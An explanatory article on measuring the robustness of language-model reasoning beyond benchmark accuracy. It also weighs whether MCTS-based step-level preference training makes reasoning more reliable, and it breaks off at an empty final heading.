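# Measuring the robustness of reasoning in language models beyond benchmark accuracy

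## What robust reasoning means and what accuracy leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. Developers compare models by giving each one the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and measuring its accuracy, the percentage of its final answers that match an answer key. Accuracy measures only how often one attempt at those questions, as worded, ends in the right answer, and not whether the model would succeed again on a second attempt or after a change of wording, or whether the steps it wrote support its answer.

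Reasoning is robust if it stays correct across repeated runs and when the problem is rewritten in ways that don't affect the answer, responds to changes that do affect the answer, and rests on sound steps. A model can score well on a benchmark and still lack any of these properties. This matters most when someone cites a higher accuracy score as proof that a new training method makes models more reliable.

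### How a model writes an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. With the temperature setting at 0, the procedure always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it makes a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" a model gives "56" a probability of 97% and "54" a probability of 2%. At temperature 0 it should write 56 every time. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, it will write 54 in about one run out of fifty, and the rest of the output will continue from 54.

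Even at temperature 0, a model's output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that an open-weight Qwen3 model, asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum, and on a server that order depends on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

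The effect grows in a long calculation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same small reasoning model on the same set of competition mathematics problems at temperature 0, using twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Most models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such steps from the large models of the time by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after examples with working it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Writing the steps before the answer helped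 accuracy, which stayed close to its level without steps when the researchers had the model write a row of dots instead or put the steps after the answer. These results don't show that the chain is a full record of the computation inside the model, which Wei and colleagues left as an open question.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A scoring program usually grades only the final answer and ignores the working before it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes a typical one for grade-school mathematics. The program takes the final answer given in an agreed format, or the last number in the text if no answer appears in that format, and marks it correct if it is within 0.1% of the reference answer.

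Because a model's answers can vary between runs, careful evaluators give it each problem several times and average the results. This average is accuracy in the strict sense, also written pass@1, which is the share of single attempts that end in the correct final answer. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in how consistently they solve each problem. Suppose both score 80% on a hundred problems, but one always solves the same eighty and never the other twenty, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Over five runs, the consistent model gets eighty problems right every time, while the erratic one gets only about thirty-three right every time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Users can learn which problems not to give the consistent model, but they can't avoid the erratic model's errors this way because it can fail on any problem.

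### Three kinds of training

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this later training, sums up three of the methods: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning on checked answers teaches judgment.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example solutions. The model learns the layout and habits of the examples, including any bad habits.

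In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. If the program checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches it by luck gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

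Preference training teaches a model to favor whichever of two continuations of the same text has been marked as better. Some versions first train a separate reward model to predict the marks, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. The marks can come from people, another model, or a search that tries alternative reasoning steps and records which tend to lead to correct answers.

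Search-based preference training trains a model on pairs from such a search. It is attractive because it can compare one step with another, whereas a check of the final answer passes or fails the whole solution. An accuracy score cannot show whether this makes the model more reliable or only more accurate on the benchmark.

### Four properties in one word problem

The table illustrates the four properties of robust reasoning with a short problem: "A bakery fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 56 − 30 = 26. For each property, the table gives invented model outputs that pass and fail the test.

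| Property | What the tester does | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct result over repeated runs | Puts the original problem five times | 26, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 26, 26, 24, 26, 26 |
| Same correct result under harmless rewrites | Adds that 4 of the trays are blue | 26 | 22 |
| Different response when the problem changes in a way that matters | Changes "sells 30 rolls" to "sells all but 30 rolls" | 30 | 26 |
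| Sound steps | Reads the working for the original problem | 7 × 8 = 56; 56 − 30 = 26 | 7 × 8 = 54; 54 − 30 = 26 |

The failure in the bottom row is the one a benchmark would never catch. The first line gives 7 × 8 as 54 rolls instead of 56, and the second gives 54 − 30 as 26 instead of 24. The two errors cancel, so the final number matches the key and the model gets full marks. This also happens with real models. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in the correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. They tested a 2022 model on grade-school problems, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

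Each property needs its own test because a model can pass one and fail another. A program that printed 26 for every question would get the top two rows of the table right. Only the altered question, where the right answer is 30, would expose it. A tester can also make the problem unsolvable, for instance by deleting "with 8 rolls each". The right response is then to point out that the tray size is missing.

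Agreement alone is not enough either, since a model that answered 24 five times would be consistent and wrong. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for rewritten problems by counting only those the model solved in their original form. The robustness score therefore depends partly on accuracy, and it is undefined for a model that solves none of the original problems.

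### Robustness, capability and calibration

Capability is what a model can solve given enough attempts. Researchers usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass^k, the chance that all k are correct, measures reliability. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers, each with 80% confidence, about eighty are right.

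A capable model can lack robustness because sampling can produce many ways of working through a problem, and only some of them are good. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a wide gap between accuracy and consistency, even on questions that look easy for the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but stayed consistent across logical reformulations, such as a double negation or the contrapositive, in only 60.3% of problem families (an original problem together with its rewrites). A family is harder to get through than a single question, but even ten independent answers at 98.9% accuracy would all be right about 90% of the time. Occasional slips therefore do not explain the low consistency, and the reformulations themselves must be causing errors. With reasoning mode switched on, the model's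 consistency rose to 85.4%.

Training can narrow such a gap, but it doesn't always. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and sixteen attempts at each paraphrase. Before further training, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved 53% of the problems in at least one paraphrase and 26% in all three. After it, the model solved 89% and 84%, so it could solve more problems and was far less sensitive to wording. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning barely changed the results of an older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which went from 46% and 21% to 45% and 20%.

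A less accurate model can also be steadier under some changes. Golsefid tested four models on 100 grade-school problems, then altered the problems step by step. On the original problems, gpt-4o-mini scored 89% and phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, scored 72%. When Golsefid padded the problems with irrelevant or unneeded text, gpt-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply while phi4-mini's held steady, and phi4-mini scored higher on the most heavily padded problems. But phi4-mini was not more robust in general, because misspellings and garbled words hurt it much more than they hurt gpt-4o-mini.

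In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as the larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. On their measure, an agent that fails a task every time also gets the highest score for consistency. This is reasonable if consistency is to be measured separately from capability, but it means that a high score alone doesn't show that an agent can do the task.

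A model can be well calibrated without being accurate or consistent. For example, if it solves a problem in half its runs and reports 50% confidence, it is well calibrated but unreliable. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time with full confidence is consistent but badly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models while consistency had improved little, so progress on one is poor evidence of progress on the other.

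### How testing beyond accuracy began

The idea of testing behavior separately from accuracy came into language research from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for writing many small tests of a system without looking inside it. Some tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city's name for another, and others make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. The two middle rows in the table above are based on these two kinds of test. Three commercial systems for detecting positive or negative opinions failed at least 90% of the tests built on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

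*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models on seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, robustness and calibration. It measured robustness as a model's worst result across several altered versions of a question. Accurate models tended to be robust too, but there were large exceptions. One model's score on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the test included changes such as typing errors. The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied, with higher accuracy accompanying better calibration on one benchmark and worse calibration on another.

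All of those systems are now obsolete, and leading models have since contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the same generation of models still makes mistakes on elementary questions, which were selected because at least one model had got them wrong. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and close variant right.

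Unreliable reasoning is also much less of a problem in research mathematics than in most settings, because a proof checker can reject a hundred bad attempts and keep the one that works. Capability therefore matters more than reliability there. Most users have no such checker and see only one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

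## How search results become preference training

Search-based preference training tries to filter out bad reasoning steps before a user sees an attempt. It runs a search on practice problems, then trains the model to be more likely to write the better steps the first time.

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe such a method in full. They took the idea from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games by alternating between search and training. Their main model was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. They ran the mathematics searches on 24,000 training problems from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

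### Growing the tree

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of partial solutions. The root is the problem, and each branch adds one reasoning step. Let s be a partial solution, let a be a possible next step (at most 64 tokens long in these experiments), and let s′ be the partial solution after adding a. As it runs, the search updates N(s), the number of times it has visited s; Q(s, a), the value of taking step a from s; and V(s), the value of s.

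Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every node it takes the step with the highest score on the PUCT formula:

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

The Q term favors steps that have turned out well so far, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for steps the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. The term p(a) is the probability the model gives to step a, divided by |a|^λ, where |a| is the length of the step and λ controls how heavily the formula penalizes long steps. Each visit raises N(s′), which shrinks the bonus, so a high-probability step loses its early advantage if it turns out badly.

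When the search reaches a node without branches, the model proposes new steps. For mathematics, it proposed five options for the first step and three for each later step, down to a depth of four. The search also simulates further steps until it reaches a complete solution or the length limit.

Xie and colleagues score each partial or complete solution with R(s) = O(s) + C(s). The outcome term O(s) is 1 for a finished solution with the correct answer, −1 for one with a wrong answer, and 0 for an unfinished solution. The self-evaluation term C(s) is the probability the model assigns to the option "correct" when asked whether its own solution is heading in the correct direction. The reward for a step, r(s, a), is the change it makes to the score, R(s′) − R(s).

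Suppose an unfinished solution has a self-evaluation of 0.6. If the final step reaches the correct answer and has a self-evaluation of 0.8, the score rises from 0.6 to 1.8, so the reward is 1.2. If the final step reaches a wrong answer and has a self-evaluation of 0.3, the score falls to −0.7, so the reward is −1.3.

The search then works back from the end of the path to the root and updates every node on the way:

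- Q(s, a) becomes r(s, a) + γ · V(s′), where the discount γ sets how much later rewards count.
- V(s) becomes the average of Q(s, a) over all the steps tried from s, weighted by their visits.
- N(s) goes up by 1.

Through this backup, a check of the final answer affects the value of a step in the middle.

### From values to a preference pair

Suppose the search has tried three next steps from the same partial solution, with values of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 and visit counts of 12, 5 and 3. The value of the partial solution is then (12 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3) / 20, or about 0.6. The steps with the highest and lowest values, 0.9 and −0.3, form the preference pair. Xie and colleagues take one such pair from each depth of the tree, at a node with many visits and a wide spread of visits among its branches.

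A search can separate steps to which the model gives almost the same probability. In one of their real search trees, for a question about balancing a chemical equation, the model gave two possible last steps probabilities of 0.380 and 0.388. The search gave the first a value of 0.71 and the second a value of −0.45.

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy. Call the chosen step w and the rejected step l. Let π be a step's probability in the model being trained and π₀ its probability in the reference model. The margin h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the chosen step:

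h = log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − log [π(l) / π₀(l)]

If the two models are identical, h is 0. If h is 2, the odds of the chosen step against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(βh) − α · log σ(−βh)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β, 0.1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy. The label smoothing α allows for the chance that the search labeled the pair backwards. Xie and colleagues calculate it from the visit counts as α = 1 / (N(w)/N(l) + 1).

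In the example, α is 1 / (12/3 + 1) = 0.2. At margin 0 the loss is 0.693. At margin 2, βh is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8 × 0.598 + 0.2 × 0.798, or about 0.638.

Without smoothing, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when βh equals log(N(w)/N(l)), which in the example means a margin of about 13.9, and it rises beyond that. A pair with equal visit counts therefore does not push the model away from the reference copy. If the search has visited the lower-valued step more often, α exceeds 0.5 and the loss pushes the model toward that step. PUCT should make this uncommon because it keeps returning to high-valued steps.

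Visit counts also depend on wording. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a case in which some steps express the same or closely related reasoning in different words, while another step takes a distinct approach. If the 12 visits in the example had been split seven to five between two wordings of one idea, α for the more visited wording would have been 0.3 instead of 0.2.

After each round of training, the updated model runs the next batch of searches. In the mathematics experiments, a search took about two minutes per problem. One pass through all 24,000 problems would have taken about 30 days on a single A100 chip, but Xie and colleagues could usually stop after 30% of the problems.

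### What the variants change

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler search called tree-of-thought. The model proposes ten next steps, judges whether each is "likely" or "impossible" to help answer the question, and keeps the five best. After the search selects a path, each step on it becomes a chosen example, and its siblings off the path become rejected ones. The method needs no answer key, but its labels can be no better than the model's own judgment.

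Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, keep MCTS but base the values on checked final answers alone. They add a value model, a small extra output layer that predicts the value of a partial solution. Their loss adds two terms to the DPO loss. One penalizes the value model unless it rates the chosen step higher than the rejected one by a set amount, and the other penalizes a mismatch between βh and the difference between the two ratings. The value model can then guide a search when the model answers new questions. A score for this method may therefore come from the trained model alone or from the model plus a search, so it helps to check which was used.

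Training on only the best and worst items leaves out everything between them. *TPO* (Tree Preference Optimization; Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) instead uses a ranked list of ten complete solutions to each problem. ChatGPT scored the solutions from −100 to 100, given a correct solution for reference. Each pair of solutions adds a DPO term to the loss, with more weight when their scores are further apart and when swapping them would change the ranking more. With only two solutions and no weights, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

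Liao and colleagues also weight the term for each pair of corresponding steps by one plus the steps' similarity in meaning. Identical steps cancel out, so the largest remaining weights fall on steps that mean nearly the same thing in different words. They do this to emphasize the differences between solutions that share most of their steps, but the weighting could also train the model to prefer one wording to another.

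### The argument that this makes reasoning reliable

The case for expecting more reliable reasoning, and not just higher scores, has four premises:

1. Search locates the faulty step in a failed solution.
2. Using that step as a negative example makes the model less likely to write it.
3. Fresh samples, taken from the latest version of the model, contain the errors that the model currently makes.
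4. Training stores the benefit of the search in the model, so users get it from a single attempt.

Chen and colleagues compare this with how people learn mathematics. Someone who hears only that a whole solution is wrong doesn't know what to change, but they can avoid the mistake next time if they find the step where they made it.

If all four premises hold, repeated runs should become more consistent, because each run is less likely to take a bad step. But the argument doesn't cover rewritten problems. Each preference pair comes from one wording of a problem that has an answer, and the loss doesn't reward the model for treating two wordings alike or for noticing that a problem has become unsolvable. A model might learn to do these things as a side effect, but finding out requires testing it on rewritten problems.

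### Does search locate the faulty step?

A low value means solutions containing the step tended to end badly. The step may well be wrong, but a correct step also gets a low value if the model can't complete the approach that step begins, and a wrong step gets a high value if a later error cancels it. The bakery solution whose two errors cancel would earn the full outcome reward, and only the self-evaluation could count against it.

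Self-evaluation is a weak check when the model has no example answer to compare with. Xie and colleagues measured how often self-evaluation scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On MATH, the rate was 76.6% with an example answer in the prompt and 48.1% without one. On the easier GSM8K problems, the rates were 74.7% and 62.0%.

The preference labels had the same weakness. In the mathematics experiments, 81.2% of them were accurate without reference solutions, so almost one in five was wrong, and label smoothing only softens the effect of those errors. Accuracy was 97.9% with reference solutions, but that is a different kind of training, in which the model learns partly from worked solutions supplied by someone else. The lower figure is the better guide for problems without worked solutions.

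A model may learn some things better than others, even from accurate labels. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, 2024) used MCTS to collect step-level pairs from GSM8K and MATH, with 500 rounds of search per problem, and kept only pairs with a large difference in value. They split each step into a thought in words and the mathematical expression that carries it out. They then trained four reward models to score steps, using different parts of this material for each.

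In the test of each reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proposed five candidates for each step and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with Llama alone. The reward models in the table started from DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| What the reward model saw | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All thoughts and expressions so far | +7.7 | +7.4 |
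| All expressions so far, without the thoughts | +7.4 | +8.5 |
| Only the newest expression | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| Everything so far and the next thought, before its calculation | +0.9 | −0.2 |

Removing the words made no statistically significant difference. Including the earlier expressions helped, so the reward models had learned something beyond checking sums about how one expression follows from another. But they were poor at judging a plan before the calculation. A version that started from another model, Qwen2-7B, did better at this on GSM8K, gaining 3.3 points, but gained only 0.2 points on MATH.

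This matters for robustness because many errors are in the plan. A model that reads "sells all but 30 rolls" as "sells 30 rolls" writes 56 − 30 = 26, which is correct arithmetic for the wrong question. Labels that mainly teach a model to judge expressions may do little to prevent such misreadings. But the evidence is indirect because Ma and colleagues deliberately left out preference training, and DPO on the same pairs might teach a model more about planning. Their searches also tended to favor short solutions. They suspected that MCTS had not followed up its best paths enough, but did not confirm this.

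### Does a negative example suppress the error?

Negative examples are useful because fine-tuning on preferred answers alone can also raise the probability of the dispreferred ones, as earlier work cited by Liao and colleagues found. DPO trains the model directly against the rejected step, but it doesn't control which step replaces it.

Suppose the three steps in the worked example are the only options, and the model gives the best step a probability of 30%, the middle one 30% and the worst one 40%. Training then cuts the worst step to 5.4% and raises the middle step to 64.6%, while the best step stays at 30%. The margin is now 2, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.638, just as it would have if the best step had become more likely. The loss would fall even if the best step became less likely, as long as the worst step's probability shrank by a larger factor.

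Xie and colleagues prove that, without smoothing, the loss reaches zero when the rejected item's probability reaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen item. They note that also training the model to imitate the best response would solve this problem, but that requires having the best response. The premise that a negative example can suppress an error is therefore true, but whether the model then reasons better depends on steps missing from the preference pair.

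### Do fresh samples match the model's errors?

Xie and colleagues support the use of fresh samples with two theorems about a simplified case. In this case, a problem has one best response and n worse ones, the labels always favor the best response, and training brings the loss to zero in each of M rounds.

The theorem on stale samples concerns training pairs from a fixed source, such as an old version of the model. Suppose the source produces a certain bad response with probability at most ε, while the model in training at some point gives that response a probability of at least c. With probability at least 1 − 2εM, the bad response never appears in the M training pairs. If it is absent, a model can reach zero loss on every pair and still give the best response a probability of at most 1 − c. For example, with ε = 0.001, M = 50 and c = 0.6, there is at least a 90% chance that a model can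 reach zero loss while giving the best response at most 40% of the time.

With fresh samples, the current model produces both responses in each pair. If it still gives a bad response a substantial probability, that response is likely to be sampled. When the loss is zero, the rejected response has zero probability, so the model never produces it again. Each round therefore removes at least one bad response, and after more than n + 1 rounds the model always gives the best one.

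Real training doesn't meet these conditions. There are enormously many possible wrong solutions, labels that are 81.2% accurate don't always favor the better response, and the smoothed loss can't reach zero (in the worked example its minimum is about 0.50). So although the theorems give a good reason to distrust stale data, they don't guarantee that fresh data will work.

Xie and colleagues also describe how fresh samples can fail. If a round doesn't suppress a mediocre response enough, the response can reappear in a later round beside a worse one, and training will then raise the mediocre response's probability again. Accuracy on their validation problems did rise and fall in cycles. On MATH, without reference solutions, accuracy was only 0.3 points higher with fresh samples than with stale ones.

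Stale data is common because reusing data takes less compute than generating it again. Liao and colleagues took most of their solutions from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and trained five models on them, so four of the five learned largely from another model's errors.

### Does the model keep the benefit of the search?

Training a model to keep the benefit of search without running the search would save a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues found that a tree-of-thought search takes on average more than 50 times as long as a single chain of thought from their trained model. Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that training keeps part of the benefit. On GSM8K, training raised their model's single-attempt accuracy from 75.9% to 80.7%, about halfway to the 85.8% it had reached before training with a search that could check answers against the answer key. Search raised the trained model's accuracy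 to 90.2%, so a single attempt still missed many problems the model could solve.

The search can only choose among steps that the model itself proposes, so training on its results will probably make the model produce correct answers it could already reach more often, but not help it reach new ones. This effect, called sharpening, could still make the model more reliable. Xie and colleagues partly got around the limit on MATH, where their model started out weak, by adding steps from reference solutions.

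Training can also teach a model harmful habits. After the search-based training, the model tended to write longer chains of thought, which gave it more chances to make mistakes on general knowledge questions. One question asked what will increase in the atmosphere as a rain forest is cut down. Before the training, the model correctly answered "carbon" in one sentence. Afterwards, it reasoned that felled trees release carbon dioxide, that carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and that the answer must therefore be oxygen.

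### Search in training since 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why it did not scale. A value model guided each step of the search, and DeepSeek repeatedly trained both the main model and the value model on the results. But text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves. DeepSeek limited the number of branches at each node to keep the search manageable, but this could leave the search stuck on the best of a few poor options. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the main model.

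*DeepSeek-R1* adds that these failures do not mean such methods can't work. Its setup also used the answers found by the search as training data, while Xie and colleagues used preference pairs. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against scaling up the search than against learning from pairs.

Cost is another obstacle. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports spending up to 20 million tokens, or about $100, to build one tree for a difficult mathematics problem. That search estimated each value by sampling complete solutions, which is more thorough than the few short rounds that Xie and colleagues could run for each step.

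DeepSeek instead used a group-based reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, each correct attempt gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so the method doesn't identify which step was faulty.

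Trees can restore that information. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) start with a few complete attempts and generate new endings from random points in them. Comparing endings that branch from the same point can then show which choice affected the outcome. They explain that ordinary MCTS is rare in this kind of training because its rounds must run one after another, while systems that run language models work best on many requests at once.

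They also prove that, when every outcome is simply a win or a loss, comparing attempts within a tree changes the model in the same direction as step-level DPO. The two methods differ only in how they weight the change. The tree method's weight is the probability of a win times the probability of a loss, which is 0.25 when the model wins half the time but only about 0.01 when it wins 99% or 1% of the time. The DPO weight, with β at 0.1, varies much less, from 0.5 at even odds to 0.39 at 99% and 0.61 at 1%. DPO therefore keeps training the model on choices it already gets right almost every time, while the tree method concentrates on choices whose outcome is uncertain.

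In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) put MCTS inside reinforcement learning, but say that running it on every training example is computationally infeasible. They reserve it for problems that the model solves in fewer than about a quarter of its attempts, and they store correct solutions for reuse. When a search finds no correct solution, they train against the wrong solution the model was most confident in. This worked better than picking a wrong solution at random, which supports the idea that training should target the model's own characteristic errors.

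*BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree for a different aim, which is to find shorter solutions. It takes the shortest correct solution so far, goes back to the token where the model was least certain, and generates new endings from that point. It checks only the final answer and the length, so a short solution that reaches the right answer by luck can still earn the reward.

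Some researchers still build DPO pairs from search in 2026, often for models that work with images as well as text. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each step on several qualities, such as logic and agreement with the image, and guides MCTS mainly by the worst score. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 for logic, 0.9 for clarity and 0.2 for agreement with the image, while another scores 0.6 on all three. An average would favor the first, which misreads the image, but the worst score favors the second. The DPO pairs compare whole solutions, so the method loses the step-level comparison on which the original argument depends.

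*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses MCTS to produce four kinds of reasoning: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong. Pairs drawn from these four kinds can keep a model from treating length as a sign of quality.

*Learning How to Cube* (2026) trains a model to split a hard logic problem into easier parts. It pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring options from MCTS for DPO, much as Xie and colleagues did. But these options are only decisions, with no reasoning for the model to learn from, so the researchers had a teacher model write reasoning to go with them. Here, the search provides evidence about the decisions but not about whether the reasoning that precedes them is sound.

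## How much of the gain comes from the search

When a model scores higher after search-based preference training, the search is only one possible cause. The model has also trained on more problems, learned the answer format and learned from its own right and wrong solutions, none of which requires a search. To separate these causes, a tester compares the model with versions that received the same other training but no search.

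### The comparisons a tester needs

| Compare the search-trained model with | If the two score about the same |
|---|---|
| The same model before training, under the same test settings | The training achieved little |
| The model fine-tuned on the same problems | Practice on the subject explains the gain |
| The model trained on solution-level pairs from plain sampling | Preference training helps, but the search adds nothing to it |
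| The model trained on pairs from a stale copy of itself | Searching once, with the original model, is enough |
| The model after another kind of training with equal compute | Extra training explains the gain |
| The untrained model's majority vote over many samples | The model could already find the answers |

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of their model on solutions from the same tree-of-thought search, rather than on the dataset's own answers. One version learned only from the best solutions and the other also learned from the rejected steps, so any difference between them came from using those steps. Their headline gain, an average of up to 4.3 percentage points, is over the model before fine-tuning and therefore includes whatever fine-tuning alone would have added.

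A search generates many partial and complete solutions for each problem, so for a fair comparison, plain sampling should generate about as much text.

The same applies to training compute. Wu and colleagues compared their DeepSearch method with continued ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point and with the same configuration. Even this doesn't guarantee equal compute, because the search generates extra text at each step.

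Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many answers to a question from a model and picks the most common one, with no training required. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and three different wrong answers in 25%, 20% and 15%. A single attempt fails 60% of the time, but with enough samples the majority vote is almost always right. If the most common answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. A trained model that only matches the vote's accuracy is still useful because it needs just one attempt, but it has probably not learned to solve new problems.

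### Mathematics results from 2024

Xie and colleagues ran most of these comparisons on Mistral-7B. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SciQ is a science benchmark that was not in the training data.

| Version of the model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
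| Fine-tuned on mathematics and code (starting model) | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
| Tuned directly on answers, without chains of thought | – | – | 73.9 | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Step-level pairs from a stale model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| Solution-level pairs from the current model | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Step-level pairs from the current model | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |
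| Step-level pairs plus reference solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – | – |

The gains in the paper's abstract, 5.9 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on MATH, come from the version that also used reference solutions. Without those solutions, the gains are 4.8 and 3.3 points.

Training on solution-level pairs from plain sampling, with a comparable compute budget, gained 3.8 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. The search therefore added one point on GSM8K and did 0.7 points worse than plain sampling on MATH. Gaps this small may be due to chance, so nearly all of the gain probably came from preference training on the model's own solutions. Reference solutions mattered more on MATH, where they added 2.5 points.

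The starting model is a fairly strong baseline because its fine-tuning data already included the problems that Xie and colleagues later used for the searches. Practice on those problems therefore does not explain the gain. A stricter test would also have continued the fine-tuning for as long as the preference training took.

Xie and colleagues also list results for Math-Shepherd, a method that trains a separate model to score steps and then uses reinforcement learning. It raised the accuracy of another fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 77.7% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.2% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains of 6.4 and 4.8 points are larger than those from search without reference solutions, but the two methods started from different fine-tuning data, so the comparison doesn't show which works better.

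### Science and everyday knowledge

On ARC-Challenge, the search-based method scored 15.8 points higher than the starting model, the largest gain reported in the abstract. But Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model only on mathematics and code, so any practice on science questions was likely to help it. The search-based method reached 76.4%, compared with 73.9% for direct tuning on the same training data and 75.3% for training on solution-level pairs, so its advantage over these methods was 2.5 and 1.1 points.

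Even that last point depends on how the search was set up. The reported score comes from a search with four options for the first step and two for each later one. With three options at every step, accuracy was 74.7%, lower than with solution-level pairs. The paper reports no similar tuning for the solution-level version.

On CommonsenseQA, direct tuning won by 4.5 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model lacked some of the knowledge the questions required.

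The same benchmark also provides the paper's best evidence for step-level pairs, which beat solution-level pairs by 11.7 points. On SciQ the step-level version scored highest, but only 0.9 points above solution-level pairs. Xie and colleagues stopped the search-based method after it had used less than half of the training data, while direct tuning used all of it. This is an advantage when training problems are scarce, but not when compute is scarce, because the searches use so much of it.

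The comparison with a stale model is less clear. On ARC-Challenge, training on pairs from the current model gave a score 5.6 points higher than training on pairs from the stale one, which fits the argument for fresh samples. But the stale version had used only 19% of the training data when its training stopped, compared with 48% for the version trained on current pairs, so the difference in training data may explain part of the gap.

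### Voting against training

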